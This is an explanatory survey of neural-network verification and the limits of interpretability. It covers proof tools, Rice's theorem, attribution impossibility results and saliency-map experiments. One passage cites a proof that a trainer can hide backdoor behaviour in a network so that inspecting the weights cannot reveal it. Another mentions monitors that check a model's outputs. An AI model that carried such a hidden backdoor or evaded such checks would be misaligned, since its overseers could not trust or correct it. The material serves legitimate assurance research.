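| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Regions around known paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
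| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images with networks trained to be provable | not given | Small changes to all pixels | 27 | 11 | 22 |

When researchers first tried the aircraft problems, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to difficulty. The tools did better on a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters than on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Language models are also transformers, but the ones in this test had only two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the test, had removed the easiest problems.

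Current verifiers could probably determine whether the pneumonia network from the 1990s meets the hospital's requirement that adding asthma to a record must never lower the risk score. This is a monotonicity requirement, and the competition includes others like it for networks that help to run databases and video streaming. α,β-CROWN settled all 194 problems in that group.

Training a network to be easier to verify also makes it less accurate. On a standard set of small images, one network trained this way was right 83.5% of the time. The verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the network's answer was right and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. Another such network was right 57.2% of the time, and the verifier could prove the same for 35.5% of the images with changes of up to 8/255.

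These results also provide less assurance than the proof of seL4, because most of them come from complicated tools that nobody has verified. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool, Agate, did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. Many of the methods also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network rounds its numbers when it runs.

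Some wrong proofs might go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 small-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have had a better method, and nobody found a counterexample. But the people who set the problems had already removed most of the images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

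### Which requirements people can write down

Most of the image problems ask whether a network is robust. If a photograph x⁰ has the correct label c, the requirement is

score for c > score for every other label, for every x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i

A robustness requirement is easy to write because it doesn't have to define what makes something a picture of an aeroplane. It needs only a labelled photograph and agreement that tiny changes don't alter what the photograph shows. This also makes the requirement modest. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a network that recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture. Such a network could be provably robust, since tiny changes leave the padding almost intact.

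Sentences are harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 2/255. The sentence benchmark therefore uses a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. It takes paraphrases of a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, and draws the smallest box that contains all of their numbers. The tool then tries to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, it found a point where the network was wrong. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

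Proving something about a whole language model would require a description of the set of inputs, because there are too many to try one by one. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), proofs become practical only when the inputs have a structure that a tool can exploit, such as a formal grammar.

Even then, the tool needs a property to prove, and "honest" has no agreed formula. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, suggests that a system is dishonest if it states something it "believes" to be false. This definition is usable where researchers can determine what a system assesses to be true, but the statement calls the concept "operationally undefined" where they can't.

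"Harmless" is hard to define formally for a different reason. The same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, so a formula would have to describe the reader and what happens next as well as the text.

People can prove narrower properties. For example, a developer can guarantee that a chatbot never shows users any phrase on a fixed list by putting a short filter after the network and verifying the filter. The guarantee holds whatever the network does, but it covers only the listed phrases, so the model could still express the same ideas in other words.

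### Turning explanations into proofs

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to use that understanding to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to return the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running such a network on all of them would be one way to prove how accurate it is.

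A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism, which is to give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most. The proof can therefore group inputs that share the same largest number and bound the worst-case effect of the other numbers on the answer. The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

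This tests whether an explanation is faithful, regardless of how convincing it sounds. A valid proof can be based on a poor explanation, but the accuracy it guarantees will then be low, perhaps too low to be useful.

The difficulty comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. In a short proof, these parts are treated as noise, and the bound has to allow for all the errors pushing in the worst direction at once. The same problem loosened the interval bounds. Gross and colleagues identify the buildup of this noise as a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Their task was also unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest.

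*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies proof to a smaller part of an explanation. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads that spot a repeated name in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep attending to the same place if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. For changes up to one small size, they succeeded on all 60 prompts for the first head and on only one for the second. The heads already differed on the unchanged prompts, where the first behaved as expected on all 60 and the second on 36.

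So two heads with the same label can differ greatly in how stable they are. This is useful to know, but the regions were very small. By the team's own calibration, even a radius up to four times larger is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest token substitution, so the proof does not cover changing a single word. Beyond the first layer, the method also relies on a sampled estimate of its own error, multiplied by a safety factor. The team found no counterexamples in 450 attempts, but such testing supports a weaker claim than a proof does.

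### Arguments that allow for error

The Alignment Research Center in California has tried to relax the standard of proof instead. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless someone has given a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 10,000 small errors could each add or subtract 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10,000, but if the errors are independent, the total will typically be about 100.

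Heuristic arguments could keep estimates useful in networks too large for proof, but they lack the certainty of a proof, which stays valid when people learn more. A heuristic argument can change completely if someone notices that the errors are related. A hidden behaviour might depend on such a relationship, with many small effects that look unrelated and combine only on a rare input.

One aim is to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare for testing to reveal. Wu and Hilton tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using transformers with up to four layers and outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Methods that modelled the network's activations did better than ordinary random sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the output did better still.

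Even tiny networks have proved difficult to understand more fully. In January 2026 the center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that perform simple tasks and have 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest network that the center's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think the best use of proof is to build systems that people never have to trust. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system come with a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification under that model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

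A small program can check a proof even if finding it took great ability, so the AI system that produces the proof can be opaque. If the system designs a controller for a power grid and supplies a proof that the controller keeps every line within its limits, engineers need to trust the proof checker, the specification and the model of the grid. They do not need an explanation of how the system found the design.

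Song and colleagues describe one version, in which people extract what a network has learned and turn it into verified code. They illustrate its limits with a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method down as a program, but cannot write down how they recognise their mother. Much of what makes language models useful seems similarly hard to write down.

The model of the world is the greatest source of doubt. Even for seL4, which runs on documented hardware, the developers expect problems to come from their assumptions about the hardware. A system that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts would need a model of how people respond, which is not documented in the same way. If that model left out a way of causing harm, the proof would not cover it. A more cautious model would allow for more possibilities, but it might then be impossible to prove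 that any useful action was safe.

Supporters answer that the approach need not cover everything and could start with narrow systems, or with the software that contains and monitors a more general one. Song and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models themselves, although further work may help. That judgement carries some weight because people who co-wrote the 2024 proposal were involved in the statement. Dalrymple contributed to it, and Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were on its planning committee.

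### Proofs written by AI

Verification has been rare in ordinary software largely because it takes so much work. Specialists had to write about 20 lines of proof for every line of code in the seL4 microkernel. AI is well suited to this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid proofs it writes.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, describes how Kim Morrison used Claude to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove that

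decompress(compress(data)) = data

Kiran Gopinathan later had an AI agent test the program with many random inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash an unverified part of the program that reads archives. The theorem is also an incomplete specification, since a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

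AI is also improving the tools for verifying neural networks. Over two months, two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect results, a better record for correctness than several tools that specialists had developed for years.

As proofs become easier to produce, the gap in verification between ordinary software and neural networks will probably widen. Developers of a compression library, a web server or a kernel can now hope to verify code that they could once only test, because they can state what the code should do. For the compression library zlib, the requirement fits on one line. AI can also help prove that a chatbot meets a requirement, but someone has to write that requirement first.

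## Theorems on what explanations and inspection cannot settle

Even when people have written a precise requirement, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program meets it. The mathematician Henry Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation for any requirement that depends only on what a program does when it runs, such as never printing a password, provided that some programs meet it and others don't.

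The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a program D could read the text of any program, check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then do the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

Now suppose that someone had a perfect checker for the property "never prints LAUNCH". To find out whether a program A stops on an input i, they could write a new program T:

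run A on i, ignoring anything it prints; then print LAUNCH

T prints LAUNCH if and only if A stops on i, so the checker's verdict on T would reveal whether A stops, which contradicts Turing's result. The same construction works for other properties, with a different second step.

The absence claim is about a property of this kind, because it concerns everything a system might do on any input. The process claim is not, because two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways, and Rice's theorem applies only to properties that such programs must share.

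### Particular programs and finite networks

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI that can run arbitrary programs. But undecidability applies to a class of programs, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem does not rule out deciding the question for a particular program. Rice's theorem also applies to operating systems, yet the developers of seL4 proved what their kernel does.

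The theorem also allows for checkers that are never wrong but sometimes give no answer, such as interval bounds computed with exact arithmetic.

A neural network is often a simpler case than a general program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to arbitrary AI models but makes an exception for standard networks, which do a fixed amount of calculation and always stop. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and check every output. At a billion inputs per second, this would take about 20 hours for a network that takes 46 yes-or-no facts about a patient, but a network that takes a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible inputs. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, as it is for tools that verify networks without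 trying every input.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently powerful mathematical framework leaves some true alignment properties unprovable. These need not include the properties people care about. For a network with finitely many inputs, a complete table of its inputs and outputs would itself be a proof.

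Systems that run for an unlimited time are harder. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for machines built from recurrent networks, which feed earlier results back into later steps. Melo and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents. A language model always finishes computing its next word, but a program that keeps calling the model until it outputs a stop signal might never stop. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again, though there may still be far too many cases to check.

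Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts already proved to have the desired property, instead of training an arbitrary model and checking it afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge program checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

People might want an explanation simple enough to understand even if they could check a network completely. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does. If the second model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. So if the black box is too complicated to understand, any explanation people can understand must differ from it on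 at least one input.

Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must differ from that model on at least one input. Rao measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, the explanation's short program would also reproduce the model, so the model would be just as simple.

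This measure of complexity does not depend on the number of weights. If one of the small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers never made a mistake, "return the largest number" would describe its outputs perfectly, however many weights it had. Nobody has a general method for finding the shortest equivalent program, so it is hard to tell how much of a large network's apparent complexity is needed to produce its outputs.

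An explanation that is wrong somewhere can still be useful. Suppose a simple model's risk score is always within 0.05 of a network's score, and the simple model never scores above 0.80. Then the network never scores above 0.85, even if the two scores differ on every input. Proving the 0.05 bound could be difficult, but Rudin's argument doesn't show that it's impossible.

Without such a bound, we need to know where the errors are. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, nobody can trust it without knowing which 10% it gets wrong. If a bank's model refuses 10% of applicants, the explanation "it approves everyone" also agrees with the model 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every refusal.

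How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for bugs can test each suspicion by running the model, so a wrong explanation only wastes time. A doctor may need an explanation that is accurate only for patients like the one being treated, and Rao notes that such a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one. But even a very high agreement rate is not enough to establish the absence claim.

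Rudin's argument also applies only to explanations meant to replace the model. The statement "Asthma lowered this patient's score" is not meant to reproduce the model's other outputs, so it can be completely true.

Her second objection is that an explanation could match every output and still misdescribe how the system produced them. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and COMPAS seems to combine them in a way the simple model could not represent. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

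Rudin prefers models that people can read directly. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Her argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal or medical records. Nobody has a comparably simple replacement for a large language model.

### Attributions that fit opposite behaviour

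Feature attribution methods do not try to replace a model. They give each input feature a share of the credit for one output, as heat maps do for pixels. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that people often count in their favour. The first is completeness:

sum of the attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

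The baseline is whatever the method compares the input with, such as a black image or the training data. The second property, linearity, applies when a model adds up separate functions of each feature. Each feature's attribution must then be the one it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's chance of recovery from the daily dose of a drug and nothing else. The patient takes 6 mg, and the baseline is no drug. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to be f(6) − f(0). Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the doses shown:

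| Model | 0 mg | 4 mg | 5 mg | 6 mg | 7 mg | Attribution at 6 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | +30 points |
| B | 20% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | +30 points |
| C | 50% | 46% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 0 |

A doctor who sees +30 points might conclude that a higher dose would help more. That is true under model A, but under model B a higher dose would make things worse. In model C the dose has an attribution of zero, which suggests that it doesn't matter, yet C is identical to A between 5 and 7 mg.

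The attributions are not mistaken. They correctly compare 6 mg with no drug, while the doctor wants to compare 6 mg with 7 mg.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input, for any two kinds of behaviour near it. They assume that features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models can combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as moderately large ReLU networks can. Under these assumptions, a rule for reading attributions that is right at least 90% of the time about every model of one kind can't guarantee being right more than 10% of the time about models of the other kind, while tossing a coin guarantees 50% for both.

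The theorem does not apply to very simple classes of models. For example, if the doctor knew that recovery changed linearly with the dose, +30 points over 6 mg would mean 5 points per mg. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack the two properties. One such method is the gradient, the slope of the output at x, which gives the right answer for small enough changes.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't limit what people can learn by running the model. The doctor can run a counterfactual test by entering 7 mg and checking the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such tests it might take to tell whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially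 with the number of features, so this approach suits questions about a few features.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative results to more methods, for models of tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left possible. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because changing the function in a tiny region around that point can produce any gradient there without affecting predictions on a given set of other inputs. Any finite number of gradients is uninformative for the same reason. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth.

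An explanation that covers a whole region can be informative even for very complex models. An example is the rule "everyone over 80 with low blood pressure is high risk", if it holds without exception. If it holds for only 99% of such patients, it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. But random sampling cannot show that a rule has no exceptions, so showing this might require a proof.

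This standard is demanding because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave to future work explanations that only make some behaviour less likely, and they say that local explanations can still be useful for exploring data and debugging. For high-stakes uses, they advise supplying further information with the explanation, such as how complex the model is or how quickly its output can change.

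### Several mechanisms for one network

One response to these results is to look inside the network and work out its algorithm. But several algorithms may fit equally well. Consider XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as

(x or y) and not (x and y)

or as

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

Both formulas give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so examining the network's activations might seem enough to tell which one it uses.

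Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average that were consistent with their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

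The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two XOR formulas and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions just as each formula's intermediate steps would. Both formulas fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to neurons.

Larger networks had even more explanations. Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was unused. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

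These networks are tiny, and the tests don't show that the intact networks rely on the circuits found. The team tested a circuit by removing everything else and running what was left, which shows only that the circuit could compute XOR alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. It is not yet clear whether stricter criteria would leave only one explanation.

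Some explanations that look different may describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on a task that involved copying a word fragment from earlier in the text. They extracted 75 circuits using common and rare fragments. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of fragment generally worked for the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules and were able to distinguish the rules with it.

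This does not settle the question for other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when looking for circuits and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if the available ones let people predict and control the network. For safety, this seems right as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about whatever matters. If one implies that a network will ignore a patient's asthma and another implies that it won't, someone can test the network on suitable records. But explanations whose predictions match on every input tried so far may still differ on an untested one, which is a problem for the absence claim.

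Another suggestion, from Schuster and Boge's *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), is to trust an explanation more when different methods produce it and each method is robust by itself. Agreement is good evidence only if the methods would not all make the same mistake. In the drug example, every complete method must give model B an attribution of +30 points, so the doctor would learn nothing new from seeing SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree. Software engineers had a similar problem when separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs.

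### Worst cases and ordinary training

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions about the network's design and about cryptography, a network can contain behaviour that even examining every weight cannot reveal. Their result assumes a trainer who deliberately hides the behaviour, so it is a good reason not to rely on inspection alone when the weights come from someone untrustworthy, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident.

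The other results have a similar limitation. A theorem about every network in a class must account for the most misleading one, but training produces only some of those networks and probably favours some kinds over others. For example, Günther and colleagues' proof uses functions that change abruptly in an arbitrarily small region around the input, but it doesn't show how often training produces such functions. No one has proved that training avoids misleading cases in general, either.

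Worst-case theorems have sometimes been a poor guide to practice and sometimes a good one. Checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but the best tool still settled most of the problems in the 2026 competition. The attribution theorem requires only that misleading models exist, but when Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on networks trained in the usual way on real data, the methods did little better than guessing in almost every experiment.

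## Experiments on explanations of image and tabular models

Worst-case theorems do not show how well attribution methods work on ordinary networks, so researchers have also tested the methods on networks with known faults, which they had often planted themselves. The best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2022, and most of them test saliency maps, LIME or SHAP. People still cite these experiments on both sides of the argument about whether to use the methods at all.

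### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image. To make the simplest kind, a computer takes the network's score S for one label, such as "bird", and calculates how fast S would change if each pixel changed slightly:

map value at pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is the gradient, which a single backward pass through the network computes for every pixel. The pixels with the largest values are the brightest on the map.

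Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and there are many variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. Integrated Gradients changes a baseline, such as a black image, into the real image in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by how much each pixel changed. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which contains many coarse grids that each respond to some pattern in the image. It weights each grid by its average effect on the score, adds the grids together, and keeps only the positive values. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but replaces negative values with zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network.

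LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works like this for an image:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one weight for each visible patch. Copies closer to the original count for more, and only a few patches may have a weight.
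5. Show the user the patches with the largest weights.

The formula has to match the model only near this picture. It may fail even there, because some behaviour doesn't depend on any particular patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro".

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and measures how the prediction moves as each feature becomes known. Suppose a model predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of dying from just two facts:

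| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or under | 4% | 8% |
| Over 80 | 10% | 30% |

If the four groups are equally common, the average prediction is 13%. The model predicts 30% for a patient over 80 with low blood pressure, so SHAP divides the 17-percentage-point difference between those two facts.

If age comes first, the prediction rises from 13% to 20%, the average of 10% and 30%, and blood pressure then takes it to 30%. That gives age 7 points and blood pressure 10. If blood pressure comes first, the prediction rises to 19% and then to 30%, which gives blood pressure 6 points and age 11. SHAP averages the two orders:

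age: (7 + 11) / 2 = 9 points

blood pressure: (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 points

With 46 features, there are about 70 trillion possible sets of known features, so software usually has to estimate SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's procedure gives the same numbers as SHAP if it weights the altered copies of the input in a particular way.

Correlated features complicate this. Suppose a model uses only wheezing, and predicts 10% for patients who wheeze and 20% for everyone else. Half of the patients wheeze, and the same patients have asthma. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, learning that a patient has asthma lowers the average prediction from 15% to 10%, just as learning that the patient wheezes does. For these patients, SHAP gives each fact −2.5 points, although the model never uses asthma. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, and it correctly gives asthma zero. But for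 models that use both facts, the shortcut relies on predictions for asthmatics who don't wheeze, and the data contains none. A user has to know which version the software calculates before treating a SHAP value as evidence about how a model makes its predictions.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A saliency map can reveal what a network has learned only if the map depends on the network's learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input. After each step they made new maps and compared them with the originals. They ran the same test on small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

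The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. The results for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A person could still make out the bird after they randomised several blocks of layers. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and when the comparison included these signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

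The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, so an image's label had nothing to do with its content. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Some of these maps look right because they mostly trace the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produces output much like that of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained model. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the image, so the outline of the bird shows through whatever the gradient is. Someone who sees the bird highlighted can easily take this as evidence that the network recognised it.

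The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomisation test a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can change with the weights and still be misleading. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods to pass the test, removing much of the outline that remains in their maps when the weights are random.

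### Explanations of models with a planted cue

A more demanding test is whether explanations expose a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a spurious cue, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. One network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of children in one stage, just before puberty. They also used two other image sets, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and two other cues, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

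To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the network switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

For a tagged image and a network that relies on the tag, the ideal map highlights the tag and nothing else. The team measured how similar the real maps were to this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0. They also made the same comparison for normal networks, which ignored the tag:

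| Images | Method | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it, so a user who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the network depended on it. For dogs, the gradient maps were closer to the ideal for the network that ignored the tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods reliably revealed it.

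An engineer who has no reason to suspect the tag might look only at maps of untagged images. The team compared the spurious networks' maps of these images with the normal networks' maps. On hand X-rays, the two sets of maps were only weakly similar for three of the methods, with scores from 0.35 to 0.39, while Guided Backpropagation's maps scored 0.75. But an engineer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag.

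The team also tried TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network's score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When they supplied pictures of the tag, TCAV detected the networks that relied on it and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. They could not tell these networks from the normal ones when they tested only medical concepts, such as the bones of the wrist.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

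| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model. The median ratings support this, since none fell below the middle of the scale. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. These explanations seem to have made people slightly more doubtful of the spurious model, but not enough to reject it.

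Later that year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues after all, and proposed a way to compare different types of explanation on the same scale. All of this work concerns models that nobody has disguised, but someone who wants to mislead users can also make the explanations of an unacceptable model look acceptable.

### Explanations and human mistakes

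Earlier experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues had more encouraging results. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. However, all the students had taken a course in machine learning, and the two mistakes already strongly hinted that the classifier was using snow.

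In another of their experiments, people recruited online compared two classifiers that sorted internet posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was right about 94.0% of posts held back from training but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People who saw explanations were good at picking the second, which was the better one, whereas choosing by accuracy on held-back posts would have led them to the first. The first classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

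Nobody had told these participants what was wrong, so explanations can reveal a fault that the user does not already suspect. But the conditions were favourable, because the misleading words were common enough to appear in the few posts each person saw, and anyone could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. An engineer looking at maps of untagged X-rays has neither advantage.

Deciding whether to trust a model is also different from deciding whether to accept one of its answers. Explanations often make people worse at the second decision, because people who see an explanation tend to trust the answer more even when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed 29 results on whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 21, they did not. In three, they did, but people did as well when they saw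 the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation. The explanations clearly helped in only five, and in all five they let the user check the answer.

One of those five involved mazes. If an AI reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path, a person can follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall. This can help even if the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is 80% accurate alone and has an AI that is right 10% of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. That person can accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest alone, for an accuracy of

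0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

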